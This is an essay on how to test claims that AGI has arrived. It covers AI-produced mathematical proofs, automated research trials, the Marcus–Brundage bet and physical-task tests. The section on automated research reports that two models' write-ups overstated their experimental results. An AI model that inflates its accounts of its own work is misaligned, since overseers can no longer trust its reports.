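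An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gives this view some support. As 张 reports, they gave an AI model simulated planets that obeyed Newton's law of gravity, and the model arrived at a different wrong law for each planetary system. The model was specialised for orbits, so the result is weak evidence about general systems. The experiment also suggests a better version of the Einstein test, in which testers could simulate a universe with laws that no physicist has written down and ask a current model to find them. The answer could not be in the model's training data, and nobody would have to train a model from scratch.

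Almost everyone would fail Hassabis's test of deriving general relativity. Einstein worked on the theory for about eight years, with help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. An AI's failure would therefore not be evidence against AGI under any definition based on ordinary or well-educated adults. It would count against AGI under Hassabis's own definition, which covers all the cognitive abilities humans have. "And I mean all," he said, according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*. But passing would not be enough to meet that definition, because a system could derive relativity and still be unable to manage a diary.

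### Open problems in mathematics

Some models made new discoveries while researchers were trying to get others to repeat old ones. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He posted a four-page note and a formal proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*).

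The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous of many problems solved. In October, OpenAI had released 372 papers of new results at once. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been solved in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record was four in a year, so mathematicians and AI systems were solving these problems at 16 times the record rate.

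Most of the objections to benchmarks do not apply to these results. A model cannot have memorised a proof that nobody had written. A computer can check a formal proof, so a wrong answer key or a lenient grader cannot inflate the result. Mathematicians chose the problems, often decades before language models existed, so a company could not have designed them to suit its product. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against some people's suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples.

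A company that announces ten solved problems doesn't have to say how many it tried, and for a while this left a serious gap in the evidence. Understanding AI guessed in August that OpenAI had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it attempted. The best check then available was a list Epoch AI had fixed in advance. AI had solved three of its 50 problems, mostly less interesting ones. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that mathematicians sorted the problems by importance. djbinder's count, which ranks 100 problems by how often papers mention them, also includes failures. It had 32 successes and 68 problems still open, so selective announcements cannot explain the successes.

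It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to people. Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, and a different user might not have got the same result. People seem to have mattered less in an earlier set of ten results from OpenAI. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company as saying that the solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model, which formalised the arguments.

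The results also bear on Goertzel's complaint that Astra lacks a creative spark. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. OpenAI's papers used it to solve two problems that he considered as far apart as possible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he said he was stunned and called the solutions "deeply creative". A sceptic could object that the trick was Sauer's own. But Sauer repeats the common saying that mathematicians apply the same few tricks again and again, and by that standard the AI worked as a good mathematician does.

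Hassabis says that AI must come up with groundbreaking conjectures of its own, not just solve existing ones. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for physics, sorting discoveries into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks such as calculus. In July, the paper had examples of AI producing the first two, but only a question mark for frameworks.

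The October and November papers may contain ideas of that kind, but it will take time to find out. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for OpenAI's results, but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas could do new things with them. If in five years mathematicians are teaching students concepts that an AI invented, it will be hard to argue that AI only recombines what it has read.

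The objection about generality still stands. Mathematics has exact goals, and a model can try thousands of approaches and discard the ones that fail. A manager deciding whether to close a branch office cannot test the decision this way. The Riemann proof refutes the claim that AI cannot discover anything important, but it does not show that AI can do most kinds of mental work.

Problems like these may also run out. Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warned that AI is using up good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". He fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas, because even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first.

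### Tests of automated research

AI research is harder to evaluate than mathematics, because an idea has to work in experiments and somebody has to judge whether it was worthwhile. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test that Epoch AI built around a training method, recently invented by humans, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Agents that had never seen the paper introducing the method had to find one that worked as well.

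After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. If the human method raised a score from 50% to 60%, Sol's would raise it to 51.5% and Fable's to 50.2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results, which is a good reason to use outside judges.

Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about the ability to invent. Any test of this design has the same problem, because new models soon learn the invention in training. The comparison is also harsh, because researchers publish the ideas that worked, and a typical human researcher with the same budget might also have fallen well short of the human method used here.

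Kirgis and colleagues avoided leaks in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) by using two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering by themselves. The researchers who had originally worked on the questions judged the results and rejected both. Two questions are a very small sample, and these judges may have been hard to please, but the agents did not fail at the programming.

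Epoch AI also tested six models on eleven tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. In an earlier trial, an Epoch AI researcher found that AI failed every task he took from his own job. The tasks have changed since, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the improvement is probably real. Meeting 65% of the criteria is not the same as finishing 65% of the tasks, because one serious error may make a report useless.

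METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets the estimate of roughly doubled progress as a sign that AI may soon improve itself without people. But both findings could be right, because AI that writes code and runs experiments can make a laboratory much faster even if people still supply the best ideas.

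A better test would give a team of human researchers and a team of AI agents the same unpublished problems and the same budget. Outside experts would compare the results without knowing which team produced each one. If the agents won on, say, 15 of 20 problems, the claim that AI cannot do research by itself would be very hard to defend.

### Ten tasks and a wager

The best-known attempt to get both sides to commit to a test is a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They published the terms on 30 December 2024. If AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Marcus and Brundage agree in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "General" in AGI.

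Judges acceptable to both men will decide, and they may spend months on it and consult anyone they like. Ten separate systems would not count, though developers may adapt a single system somewhat to each task. A task can count even if nobody has done it by the deadline, as long as the judges think it was feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks.

As an ordinary bet, this would make sense for Brundage only if he thought he had more than a 91% chance of winning. Early forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave him a 17% chance, according to its page *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. They made those forecasts before most of the progress described here.

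The judges have yet to rule, so the last column of the table is only an estimate.

| Task | Level | Likely state in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and summarise it without spoilers | Ordinary adult | Unclear; it combines sight, hearing and plot |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Ordinary adult | Probably met |
| Write short biographies and obituaries with nothing invented | Ordinary adult | Unclear; small errors count |
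| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Ordinary adult | Close |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Expert | Unclear; small errors count |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description | Expert | Unclear; few people could do it either |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Best humans | Not shown |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Best humans | Not shown |
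| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Best humans | Open to dispute |
| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | Best humans | Close |

Several tasks allow no mistakes, and small error rates add up over a long text as they do over an agent's long job. A model that gets 99% of its facts right would write a 100-fact obituary without an error only about 37% of the time, so strict judges could fail it.

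The evidence on games is good but not conclusive. Leading models do extremely well on ARC-AGI-3, and Epoch AI reported in October that the best models win more than 90% of runs of the strategy game *Slay the Spire* at its basic difficulty. Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to beat it. But *Slay the Spire* is not a new game, and the games in ARC-AGI-3 are much simpler than most games people buy.

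The proof task requires the system to formalise 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Marcus and Brundage made the task easier after a mathematician raised concerns. The papers may now rely only on theorems that formal libraries already contain, or that testers can trace back to them with limited extra reading. A model that formalises its own new proofs should have a good chance of passing.

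Even if AI can do all six tasks at the ordinary and expert levels, Brundage still needs it to do two of the four hardest. Proofs would probably be one. The other would have to be a book, a screenplay or a scientific discovery, so the bet could depend on the judges' literary taste, or on whether the Riemann hypothesis counts as science. The judges would also have to decide whether Alpöge's part in the proof counts as "little or no human involvement".

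The bet makes good use of unfamiliar material and outside judges, but its pass marks are vaguer, since nobody can say exactly what makes a book "Pulitzer-caliber". A Brundage win would be much stronger evidence than a Marcus win. As one reader commented below the published terms, very few people could write a prize-winning book or make a Nobel-level discovery, so an AI could succeed at seven of the tasks and outperform nearly everyone, and Brundage would still lose the bet.

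### Strange kitchens and other untried tests

Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks because they did not want the bet to depend on advances in hardware. An earlier list by Marcus included working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) credit the idea to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who proposed that a machine should be able to enter a stranger's house and make a cup of coffee.

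This is a good test in some ways, because most adults can pass it, anyone can judge it, and a robot cannot memorise a kitchen it has never seen. Robots have improved, but recent results are for easier conditions. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts with 96% success on Mercedes-Benz production lines, which are far more predictable than a stranger's kitchen. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at ten tasks.

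A robot that passed the coffee test would not settle much of the dispute, because most of the parties define AGI as the ability to do mental work. The test matters mainly for the definition in OpenAI's charter, if "economically valuable work" includes cooking and nursing.

Wozniak's test is one of many that nobody has used to check the claims about Astra. In September 2026 AGI Society compared the model's published results with tests proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. It found evidence only from earlier GPT models for Turing's test and for a test that requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain. It noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed dimensions of intelligence, and concluded that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

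The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed testing whether AI can do the jobs people are paid to do. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) suggests a similar but more practical test, which he calls the Turing-AGI Test. A judge designs a task that takes several days and doesn't reveal it in advance, so developers can't train for it as they can for a published benchmark.

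A forum post about the proposal, *The Batch*, asks whether any human-designed test can be new enough to avoid familiar patterns. Probably none can, but people also rely on familiar patterns at work, and employers do not object. A more practical worry is that the difficulty of the tasks might range from easy to impossible depending on the judge. Using many judges and giving the same tasks to skilled people would largely solve this.

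### What would count against each position

A test like Ng's would be the most direct check on Greg Brockman's claim that AGI is here, because his standard for AGI is a model that is good enough at almost any intellectual task on a computer. Suppose judges from 100 desk jobs each set a week of work for Astra and for a competent employee. If Astra's work was unacceptable in 30 of the jobs and the employees' in only five, Brockman would be wrong by his own standard. Epoch AI's trial on its staff's work already provides some evidence that he is. Nobody can test Jensen Huang's claim until he says what he means by AGI.

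Shane Legg and Toby Walsh say AGI has not arrived because the best models still fail at basic things. A public contest could test this by offering a prize for any mental task that most eight-year-olds can do and the latest model reliably can't. If thousands of entries produced no winner, Legg and Walsh would lose their main reason for saying AGI has not arrived. One apparent weakness is already shrinking. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three recent models improve substantially over ten rounds of the board game that AI systems struggled with in July. The contest would also test ARC Prize's case against AGI, which depends on finding tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI.

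Hassabis's forecast of two to three years would be too cautious by his own test if a model with no knowledge of relativity derived it in 2027, and too optimistic if the leading models of late 2029 still had the same basic gaps as today's. Dario Amodei's forecast of AI that is better than almost all humans at almost all tasks can be checked in the same way in January 2028.

Marcus has agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, and so would count against his position. He could still deny that the system is reliable enough to be AGI.

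Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that AGI is not a milestone, so no test score would matter much to them. They would be wrong if one advance in AI transformed the economy within a year or two, before businesses had time to reorganise. The clearest evidence against them would be a win for MacAskill's side in the growth bet soon after such an advance. That win would also meet Satya Nadella's demand for fast growth, at least in the United States.
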